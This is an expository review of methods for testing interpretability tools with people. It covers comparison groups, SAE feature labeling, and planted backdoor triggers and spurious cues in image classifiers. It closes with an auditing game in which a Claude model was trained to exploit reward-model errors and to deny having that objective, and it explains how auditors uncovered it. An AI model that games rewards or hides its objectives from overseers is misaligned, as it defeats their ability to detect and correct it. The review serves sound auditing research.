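| No tool | Having the tool helps | Whether people learned from the display or just paid more attention |
| An uninformative display | The content of the display helps | Whether something simpler would help as much |
| Raw examples of the model's inputs and outputs | The tool adds something that people can't easily see for themselves | Whether another tool would add more |
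| A simpler or older tool | The new tool is better than the old one | Whether either is better than nothing |
| A fully automatic method | People using the tool add something to automation | Whether they needed the tool to do so |

A no-tool group can show that a tool changed very little, even when users' praise suggests otherwise. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its instructions. One group had a display that used the model's internal activity to predict how empathetic, toxic or flattering the chatbot would be, and the other had the same software without the display. People liked the display, and it increased their trust in the chatbot, but it did not change how they revised their designs.

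A no-tool group can also keep a tool from being wrongly blamed for a poor result. *PatchLens* describes a study in which Zhao and colleagues compared interactive tutorials with static versions of the same material and with no tutorial. Performance on the topic of language models declined in every group, including the one with no tutorial, so the tutorials probably did not cause the decline.

People may do better with a tool simply because an extra display makes them more attentive. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that controls for this. Participants study examples of an image model's decisions and later take a test without explanations. During the study phase, one group sees explanations and another sees only the images. A third group sees maps of what tends to catch the eye in each picture, which contain no information about the model. If the explanations help more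 than these maps do, extra attention is unlikely to be the reason.

Comparing two tools can show differences in how people work. In the *PatchLens* experiment, 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens tried their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. But the experiment would have needed a group with neither tool to show how much of the participants' knowledge came from the tools.

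### Three experts and 16,384 features

*DECODE*, published in November 2026, compares experts with an automatic method. It presents a system of the same name for checking descriptions of SAE features. Researchers usually have language models write these descriptions and score them too. DECODE helps an expert sort features into five categories:

- **Well explained:** the description fits the text that activates the feature.
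- **Missed syntax:** the description leaves out a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** the description leaves out a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy:** the feature activates on unrelated text, so no description would fit.
- **Arbitrary split:** two features divide one concept between them for no clear reason.

Three interpretability researchers each used the system in a three-hour session, which included a 30-minute tutorial. They assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features. For each expert, a classifier trained on that expert's labels then helped categorize the rest of the 16,384 features. One expert had previously done this kind of work in spreadsheets and said that "having a tool like this would have been much more convenient". All three valued a chart that showed whether the classifier's predictions were stabilizing.

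Many expert studies would have stopped there, but the researchers also scored the labels on a reference set of 233 features. Their measure, macro-F1, starts with two numbers for each category:

precision = features correctly given the label ÷ all features given the label

recall = features correctly given the label ÷ all features that should have it.

The category's F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

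Suppose 80 features are noisy, and an expert labels 50 features as noisy, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.62. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five categories with equal weight, so the two rarest, with 16 and 11 features, make up two-fifths of the result. A few labels in those two categories can noticeably change macro-F1 but would barely affect ordinary accuracy.

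| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert's full labeling, by hand and by classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Only the labels an expert gave by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the labels propagated by an expert's classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

An expert using the whole system therefore scored only slightly higher than a set of fixed thresholds. The labels the experts assigned by hand were much better, but the propagated labels lowered the overall score. The hand and propagated labels are not directly comparable, because they cover different features.

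Pooling raised the score to 0.62 mostly by replacing a classifier's label with one from whichever expert had looked at the feature. Little of the improvement came from experts correcting each other's mistakes, because the reference set consists of the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final label by hand, and 200 of those had such a label from only one expert. Counted across the three sessions, replacing classifier labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine. No expert gave a final label by hand to any of the other 16,151 features, so the pooled score is weak evidence about them.

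The experts caught failures that the automatic method missed. The thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87% of them in their full labelings. But the experts recognized fewer of the well-explained features (55% to 75%, against 84% for the thresholds) and fewer of the arbitrary splits (23% to 44%, against 77%). Strictness may explain part of the difference, since anyone who calls more features noisy will catch more of the noisy ones and reject more of the good ones.

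The thresholds were also a weak baseline. By default, DECODE uses them to decide which features an expert should inspect, and the researchers turned them into labeling rules for the comparison. A language model that read the same evidence as the experts would have been a stronger baseline. The researchers had such a model, Claude Opus 4.8, label all 233 features, but they used its work to create the reference labels. One of the paper's authors also labeled every feature and consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final label. Because the model had influenced the reference labels, scoring it against them would not have given a fair comparison with the experts.

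The author did not see the experts' labels and had more time per feature than they did. But the author worked from the same displays, so if a display misled everyone in the same way, the experts' mistakes would count as correct answers. The paper acknowledges that the reference set reflects one author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth. The set also contains too many hard cases, because DECODE deliberately shows experts features that are ambiguous to its classifier. Both the classifiers and the thresholds may therefore do better on ordinary features than these scores suggest.

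No expert worked without DECODE, so the scores can't show whether it improved anyone's judgment. The obvious comparison would be to give experts the same snippets of text in a spreadsheet. If they still scored about 0.60 on the features they labeled by hand, DECODE would have made their work more convenient but not more accurate.

The sessions offer some clues about what such a comparison might find. One expert noticed that one feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while another feature activated only on "state". Each feature's description was accurate, and the arbitrary split was visible only when the two were side by side. DECODE displayed them that way, and an expert with a spreadsheet of thousands of features might never have compared them. However, the automatic quality scores had little influence on the experts' decisions. One expert read the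 AI-written summaries before the snippets and later reversed three labels, which the researchers attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first impression.

### Which tool comes first

Two other studies from 2026 compared a new tool with an older one and scored people's answers. The first, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, introduces a type of model called CALM. An ordinary GAM has one curve for each input, so it can't show that the hour of the day affects bicycle rentals differently on working days and days off. A common extension, GA²M, adds heat maps for several pairs of inputs. CALM instead draws separate curves, such as one for working days and one for days off.

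Twenty-five people used both kinds of display to answer two multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects predicted rentals. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with GA²M, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference came from the question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which ten people answered correctly with CALM and three with GA²M. On the other question, 17 people were correct with CALM and 14 with GA²M. The 13 people who considered themselves advanced or expert gave 8 correct answers out of 26 with GA²M's heat maps, no better than the group as a whole, but 17 out of 26 with CALM.

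Both displays represent their models exactly, because the curves and heat maps are the models themselves. But the models differ, and the GA²M predicted bicycle rentals more accurately. Someone who chooses CALM because it is easier to read gives up some of that accuracy.

In the second study, from *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience, answered five questions about a building's predicted energy use with a conventional dashboard. They then answered five similar questions with a chatbot that could run the same kinds of analysis. They got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the chatbot, a difference of one answer out of 15. All three experts gave the chatbot the top rating for ease of use and said they would use it again.

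Everyone used the dashboard first, so the results may reflect an order effect, a change caused by when people use a tool rather than by the tool itself. In the first block, the experts answered questions about one prediction, the input that contributed most to it, its error, and what would happen if the indoor temperature were 20 degrees. The second block repeated these questions for a different prediction, so the experts couldn't reuse their answers, but by then they knew what each question meant and what kind of answer to look for. Order can also affect ratings, since people who have just struggled with a dashboard may judge whatever comes next more generously.

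Let t be the true advantage of the chatbot over the dashboard, and let s be the advantage of coming second. When everyone uses the dashboard first, the measured difference is

t + s,

and there is no way to separate the two. For people who use the chatbot first, it is

t − s.

If half the participants use each order, the average of the two differences is t, provided coming second helps equally in both orders. Crossover designs use this idea. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix and recommend varying the order in future work. In the abstract, they report the unanimous preference without mentioning the order.

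Order can also work against the second tool, because people get tired or bored. In the CALM study, everyone used CALM's display first, after instructions and five practice questions on a simpler model. Practice with the rental questions may have helped people when they moved on to GA²M, so CALM's real advantage may be larger than 20 points. But fatigue and the lack of a similar warm-up for GA²M would make it smaller. The paper advises caution about the comparison for this reason.

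The CALM result is still stronger than the energy study's, because it rests on 50 answers for each display and the older display left plenty of room for improvement. In the energy study, the experts answered 14 of 15 questions correctly with the dashboard, so the chatbot could hardly have done better. Adding a no-tool group would not have helped, because nobody could look up a prediction without software.

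### When plain examples do as well

Some of the clearest evidence for including raw examples comes from feature visualization, a method for showing what a unit inside an image model responds to. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to activate the unit as strongly as possible, producing a synthetic picture. The simple alternative is to show people real photographs that strongly activate the unit. Supporters of feature visualization argued that photographs can mislead. For example, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to.

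In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared feature visualization with example photographs and with no reference images. In each trial, people chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate a particular unit. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images from feature visualization and 92% after seeing example photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With no reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the example photographs, the study would have found that feature visualization worked very well.

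The photographs also made people faster and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew this type of network did no better than laypeople, and both groups did better with photographs. Opinions varied widely on how interpretable the synthetic images were.

This task may have favored photographs, since people had to make predictions about other photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested the advantage supporters had claimed for synthetic images. Online participants saw two copies of a photograph that activated a unit, each with a different part covered, and predicted which copy would activate the unit more strongly. Each group of 50 participants also saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

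| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| A simple program | 63% |
| Example photographs and other alternatives | 66% to 67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |

People who saw synthetic images scored 17 points above chance, but people who saw no reference images still scored 10 points above it, presumably because they guessed that the unit responded to whatever stood out in the photograph. The program also used no information about the unit and always chose the copy in which the covered area was plainer, such as a patch of sky. People who saw synthetic images scored about seven points higher than those who saw no images, about four points higher than the program, and almost no higher than those who saw example photographs. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only slightly higher than the online participants.

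*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests a reason for these results. In the network it examined, synthetic images took very different paths from natural ones through most of the layers, even when they activated the same unit at the end. Synthetic images may therefore be a poor guide to how the network handles natural ones.

Newer methods produce clearer images, but comparing these methods with each other does not show whether their images work better than photographs. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images of 100 SAE features without knowing which method made them. A new method, EnergyDPS, beat two other generators. The raters judged only how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, and did not have to predict what would activate the feature.

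Examples also helped people more than heat maps did in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). People classifying images with an AI's help did better when shown three similar images with known labels than when shown GradCAM maps. This held for machine learning experts as well as laypeople, but only five experts used the maps and only six used the similar images.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of animal built from blocks, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and trained a model to tell them apart. The animals differed in the position of their legs, but the researchers also arranged the data so that the model would learn to use color and block shape. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes affected the model's predictions, so guessing would be right 50% of the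 time.

The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output. In a first study, the researchers checked that the grid did not make the task too easy, and only 49% of people gave the right answer about color. They then randomly assigned 240 people to the grid or one of two interpretability methods, and analyzed 192 of the responses. People with the grid got 80.8% right. People with a method that gradually altered each picture to change the model's output got 84.5% right, which was not significantly better. People with a method that highlighted automatically discovered concepts got 32.2% right, well below chance.

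The grid and the altered pictures had similar totals, but people tended to make different mistakes with each. With the altered pictures, 82% of people recognized that color mattered, compared with 59% of those using the grid. But only 79% recognized that the background did not matter, compared with 96% with the grid, partly because the method changed the background slightly along with everything else. The altered pictures helped people find a flaw that they often missed in the raw examples, but led some to report one that wasn't there. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with their grid would cost about £1,400.

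## Planting a known flaw and seeing who finds it

Sixt and colleagues had arranged for the model to use color, so they could mark every answer about their block animals right or wrong. Researchers can use the same idea to test interpretability tools more generally, by planting a flaw in a model and comparing how many people find it with and without the tool.

Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, mostly between 2016 and 2024. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two early versions by Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016. In one, people saw the predictions of a model with a known bug, with or without explanations. The researchers asked them whether they would trust the model and what was wrong with its reasoning. In the other, people chose between two models with similar test performance, only one of which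 had the bug. *What Do You See?* (2020) used planted flaws to score seven explanation methods on 36 image models, without human participants. Researchers now also hold auditing games on language models.

The test has seven steps:

1. Choose a flaw that people could recognize.
2. Train it into a model.
3. Verify that the model relies on it.
4. Prepare clean models that don't have it.
5. Keep participants from knowing what the flaw is.
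6. Give some participants no tool.
7. Score the answers against the known flaw.

A mistake at any step can make a useless tool look good or a good tool look useless.

### Choosing the flaw and training it in

A planted flaw must be one that people could recognize from a perfect explanation. Otherwise everyone will fail, and the failure will look like the tool's fault. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers, which are things in the input that make the model give a particular wrong answer. They chose triggers that members of the public could name, such as a strawberry or a smiley face. Triggers that people cannot see are no use for testing a tool meant to help people, although security researchers worry about them most.

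A flaw can also be so obvious from the model's predictions that people find it without looking at the explanation. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. When the model had learned from wrong labels, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the kind of map. Most participants had relied on the predictions, so the low ratings are weak evidence that the maps helped.

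Another model in the same study had learned to rely on image backgrounds. Most participants said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people recommended the model.

To train a flaw into a model, researchers usually alter a small part of its training data. Casper and colleagues wanted a smiley face to make the model call any picture a bullfrog, so they pasted a smiley-face patch into 1 in every 3,000 training images and labeled those images as bullfrogs. A pasted patch has sharp edges, and the model could learn to react to those instead of the intended face. A tool that correctly pointed to the edges would then be marked wrong. The researchers blurred the edges to prevent this, and they also varied the patches' colors and positions.

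Some triggers were meant to work only in one kind of picture. A strawberry, for example, should make the model label a red wolf as a goose but not change its labels for other pictures. For these triggers, the researchers also added the trigger to other kinds of picture and kept the correct labels. Otherwise the model might have learned to answer "goose" whenever it saw a strawberry.

### Verifying the flaw and preparing clean models

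A model does not always learn a flaw planted in its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a colored square to the corner of some of the dog pictures in a collection of dogs, ships and cars. As the share of marked dogs grew, the model got worse at recognizing ships with the square and dogs without it. The first result shows that the square pulls other pictures towards "dog", and the second shows that the model has come to rely on the square to recognize dogs. If a model ignores the planted flaw, a faithful tool will not show it, and researchers will wrongly count this against the tool.

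Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this check into a score. One of their models estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of the hand, and the planted flaw was a hospital tag that appeared only on the pre-puberty images in the training data. To compute the score, they took X-rays without the tag that the model did not already classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and ran the model again:

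score = X-rays that the model now classifies as pre-puberty ÷ X-rays tested.

If the tag changes the model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a planted signal. They called it clean only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals (the tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background). A model between the two limits is neither, and using it would leave unclear whether there was a flaw to find.

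Clean models are necessary because people who call every model flawed will never miss a flaw. Suppose two experts each examine ten flawed models and ten clean ones. The first flags nine of the flawed models and eight of the clean ones. The second flags six flawed models and one clean one. If the study had included only flawed models, the first expert would have looked better, with a detection rate of 90% against 60%. But she flags clean models almost as often as flawed ones, and subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 10 percentage points for her and 50 for the second expert.

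Interpretability tools can raise false alarms too. Adebayo and colleagues measured this in 2022 by giving the same tagged X-ray to a clean model and a flawed one and comparing the two attribution maps. Only the flawed model relied on the tag, so the maps should have looked different. The researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones, and treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

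| Method | Match with the correct map, flawed model (higher is better) | Similarity between clean and flawed models' maps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting the tag when the model relied on it, but also the most likely to produce a similar map when the model did not. The same was true on the other two tasks, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. A study that tested only flawed models would have ranked Guided Backprop first and missed this problem.

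Clean models should resemble the flawed ones in everything but the planted flaw. When Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a network, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. A larger drop might let people spot the flawed model from its mistakes. A single clean model is not enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind for their comparisons.

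### Blinding, comparison groups and scoring

Participants who know the flaw only have to confirm it, and even a hint narrows the search. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions told participants that image models learn shortcuts, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them, and that the researchers had added some possibly irrelevant concepts to one model's list. These hints were reasonable, since the task was to remove bad concepts, but they gave participants good reason to keep looking until they found something. Their success therefore could not show that the display would alert someone who didn't already suspect a flaw.

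Every participant should receive the same briefing, because a warning alone can change people's behavior. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested this with an invented medical task in which an AI gave biased advice, and found that warnings made people less likely to take on the AI's bias. If researchers warn only the people who get the tool, they may credit the tool with an improvement that came from the warning.

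The comparison group should have no tool, rather than an uninformative display. In the experiment from *Sparks of Explainability*, people predicted the model's decisions less accurately with uninformative maps than with no maps, so a tool could beat an uninformative display and still be no better than having no tool. *VisionLogic* (2025) used both kinds of comparison in a test where 161 people learned to predict the decisions of a model that classified wolves. The baseline group had 25 people, the control group had 31, and 30 to 40 people used each of the three explanation methods.

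Smaller studies can also have comparison groups. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) divided 15 participants, all with a background in computer science, into three equal groups and asked them to decide whether image classifiers contained planted triggers. Five people per group is very few, but the researchers could at least check whether each answer was right.

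Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as finding the flaw. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked competitors to name hidden triggers in their own words. They accepted "flowerpot" for a potted plant and "wooden spoon" for a spoon, but not "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. These decisions are easy to defend, but others would not be, and researchers who make such decisions after seeing the answers may favor their own tool. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but let people succeed by guessing.

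### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

The 2023 study by Casper and colleagues is the most detailed of these early tests. They planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Four were patches pasted into the picture, such as the smiley face. Four were styles that gave the whole picture a texture, such as wood grain or jelly beans. The other four were ordinary objects that happened to be in the picture. A fork, for example, made the network classify the picture as a cicada.

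The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods without any participants. An attribution map can reveal a trigger only if the user already has a picture that contains it. The researchers gave the methods this advantage by using 100 pictures with patches pasted in, then measured how closely each map matched the patch's true location. Their baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

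Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently on both networks the researchers tested. Five others, including LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The result applies only to patches, and the researchers note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and combinations of features.

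They then tested methods that synthesize images, seven existing ones and two of their own. These methods don't need a picture containing the trigger. They start from the wrong answer, such as "bullfrog", and search for image features that make the network give it. Each method produced 100 images for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own measure.

The human test was a survey with one question for each trigger. People saw ten images from one method and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The researchers made the questions moderately difficult by choosing wrong options with colors or meanings similar to the right one. A different group of 100 people tested each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

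The table gives the average share of people who chose correctly. Feature visualization appears four times because the researchers used two mathematical ways of building the image (Fourier and CPPN) and aimed each once at the network's output and once at its internal neurons.

| Method | All 12 triggers | Patches | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, Fourier, internal | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
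| Feature visualization, Fourier, output | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| TABOR, an earlier method for recovering triggers | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, internal | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, output | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
| SNAFUE (new) | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, generator version (new) | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
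| Robust feature-level adversaries, original version | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| All nine together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |

Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to make realistic features that fool the network. SNAFUE starts with similar synthetic images and searches a large collection of real images for the ones the network treats most like the synthetic ones. These methods were clearly useful for some triggers, but even with the best one, people chose correctly less than half the time overall.

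No method worked well for styles. TABOR's 27% is more than twice the guessing rate, but its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like the correct option than the others. If so, requiring people to choose an option made the method seem better than it was. A "none of these" option would have reduced this problem.

The ranking also depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a fork, 90% of people chose correctly with adversarial patches and 1% with the generator version of robust feature-level adversaries. When it was a sandwich, the figures were 3% and 100%. A researcher who tested only one of these triggers would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the other. Surveying 100 people gives a fairly precise result for each trigger, but it doesn't compensate for having only four triggers of each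 type. Studies that plant a single flaw have the same weakness, however many people take part.

A trigger that works reliably is not necessarily easier to find. The patches and styles caused the intended mistake in 82% to 100% of the pictures that contained them, while the objects did so in 31% to 43%. But the best methods revealed the objects most often and the styles least often.

Two features of the design made the test easier than a real search for flaws. The methods were given the wrong answer to look for, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar network might have to try all 1,000 classes. The survey also had no clean model, and every question had a correct answer, so it would not have penalized a method for producing convincing images of triggers that didn't exist.

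The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP did much worse than people, and it did worst with the three methods that helped people most. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than CLIP, but it shows that researchers should check an automated judge against people before relying on it.

The 2024 competition came closer to a stricter test. The network contained four more triggers, all ordinary objects, which the organizers had kept secret. Five teams tried to name them, and two found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both of these teams compared the network with a clean one. One looked for concepts that affected the flawed network but not the clean one. Someone checking a newly trained model may have no clean version to compare it with.

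One of the two winning teams also set a new record on the original 12 triggers, though style triggers remained difficult. The organizers described finding planted triggers as "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools and warned that real flaws probably won't all resemble such triggers.

### People who were told and people who were not

Casper and colleagues told survey participants that there was something to recognize and gave them eight options. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without such help. They randomly divided 200 people into two groups and warned only one about possible flaws of the kind they had planted. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

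Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also had one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, which produces attribution maps;
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as floppy ears, affects the model's output;
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

The median ratings were as follows.

| What participants saw | Clean model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
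|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed models. Among people who were warned, only TCAV users rejected them, and only when the flaw was visible, such as the tag or the stripes. The warning alone did not help, since warned people who saw only predictions still gave the flawed models a 4.

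The researchers concluded that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. That is fair if an effective tool must make people reject a flawed model, but the ratings suggest a smaller effect. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people who had not been warned rated the flawed models one point lower than the clean ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations may have raised some doubts without making people confident enough to act on them. Ratings can't show whether these people noticed the flaw or were uneasy about something else, which is a reason to ask participants to name the flaw.

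About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. A panel of experts might do better, but they would still face TCAV's main limitation, which is that it tests only the concepts a user thinks to ask about. TCAV would not reveal the hospital tag to an expert who never thought to test for it.

### When experts "discover" a flaw the authors knew about

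Many papers demonstrate a tool by showing how it exposes a flaw. The best-known example is Ribeiro and colleagues' model that recognized wolves by the snow. Adebayo and colleagues asked why such demonstrations succeed when participants in experiments often fail to find the flaw. They argue that in the demonstrations, someone usually suspected the flaw beforehand.

Knowing the flaw makes each kind of tool much easier to use. Attribution maps reveal the hospital tag only if the user picks an X-ray that has one and asks about the pre-puberty class. TCAV reveals it only if the user tests "hospital tag" as a concept. A ranking of training images reveals it only if the user starts from a tagged X-ray and notices that the top images also have tags. In a prepared demonstration, as in the guided RAGExplorer sessions, the researchers have usually made these choices beforehand, so an expert who finds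 the tag there might never have found it alone.

Such a demonstration can still support a useful claim, because engineers often have a suspicion they want to check. But a tool for checking suspicions must also help them recognize when a model doesn't have the flaw. The false-alarm results show why this matters, because a map that highlights the tag is weak evidence if maps of clean models highlight it too. Researchers who publish a demonstration should therefore repeat it on a clean model, and say who chose the examples and what the expert knew beforehand.

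Experts in the subject can miss a planted flaw even when the explanation points to it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study, published in *JAMA*, that asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. One explanation highlighted the bones in a chest X-ray because the model had learned to estimate the patient's age.

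When the models were reasonably accurate, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with explanations and 2.9 without. The biased models made clinicians less accurate, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help. The clinicians were asked only to diagnose patients, so the result does not show how many could have found the bias if asked to look for it.

### Whether explanations contain more than people can see

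Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations might be able to reveal unknown flaws after all. They replaced the human participant with a second AI model, called a classifier, which learned to tell flawed models from clean ones by looking at their explanations. The test had four steps:

1. Train 100 flawed models and 100 clean ones to recognize simple shapes. The flaw is a small square, a stripe or random noise that appears in only one class of the training images.
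2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier to say which kind of model each explanation came from.
3. Generate explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right about these. This is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

All three kinds of explanation (attribution maps, influential training images and automatically extracted concepts) scored above 0.5. On one set of images, attribution maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00, depending on the flaw, while the other two kinds scored between 0.57 and 0.87. On a second set, attribution maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training images did better, at 0.80 to 0.89.

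The classifier could often identify a flawed model even from pictures unrelated to the flaw. On the first set of images, it scored at least 0.98 on attribution maps of unrelated classes, where the pictures contained no square, stripe or noise. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that would have alerted a person.

They also criticized the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a simple test case, attribution maps made of pure noise scored 0.97 for similarity to the correct map, while an ideal map scored 1.00. The Explainer Divergence Score for the noise was 0.51, which correctly indicated that it contained no useful information. The problem with the earlier measures may depend on the images, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images of their own. But the new score also puts different kinds of explanation on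 the same scale, which the earlier measures could not do.

The two studies' results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice a flaw, while the new score measures whether an explanation contains any information that could separate flawed models from clean ones. The flaw was also "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same flaw. That is far more help than Adebayo and colleagues gave even to the people they warned. Someone checking a model for a flaw that nobody has thought of has no such examples.

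A harder test would be to train the classifier on some kinds of flaw and try it on a different kind. If it still succeeded, builders could add it to their tools to flag when people should look more closely, though people would still have to work out what was wrong with the model.

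## Testing tools on language models with hidden behaviors

Most flaws that researchers planted in image classifiers were single wrong associations, such as linking a smiley face to "bullfrog". In a language model, they can plant a general objective that affects dozens of behaviors, then train the model to deny having it. An auditing game tests whether people or software agents can still find the objective.

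### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the best-known game with human experts. The objective they planted in the model was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a second AI model that scores a chatbot's answers during training, roughly as a human judge would. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

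The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents presenting all 52 mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the other five mistakes and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The behaviors had nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models scored them highly. This is good evidence that the model had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

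Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After exploring the model freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to identify mistakes in reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviors, which is much harder than choosing from a set of options.

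The teams did not all have the same access. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly research review, describes the differences. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, sample of the training data, SAEs | 2 | Both |
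| Weights, sample of the training data, no SAEs | 1 | Yes |
| Ordinary conversation through an API | 1 | No |

Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits, but the fastest winning team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one about reward models' mistakes. That feature led them to the training documents that described those mistakes. The winning team without SAEs wrote the beginning of the model's answers, using text that looked like private notes about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by referring to reward models.

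### What four teams can establish

This game was a small expert study, but it gave much stronger evidence than a set of think-aloud sessions would have, because the researchers knew the right answer, the participants didn't, and the score depended on what the participants found rather than whether they liked the tools. But three wins out of four are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all the results come from a single model. The teams also knew that something was wrong with that model. The study didn't include a clean model, so it couldn't measure how often they would have raised a false alarm.

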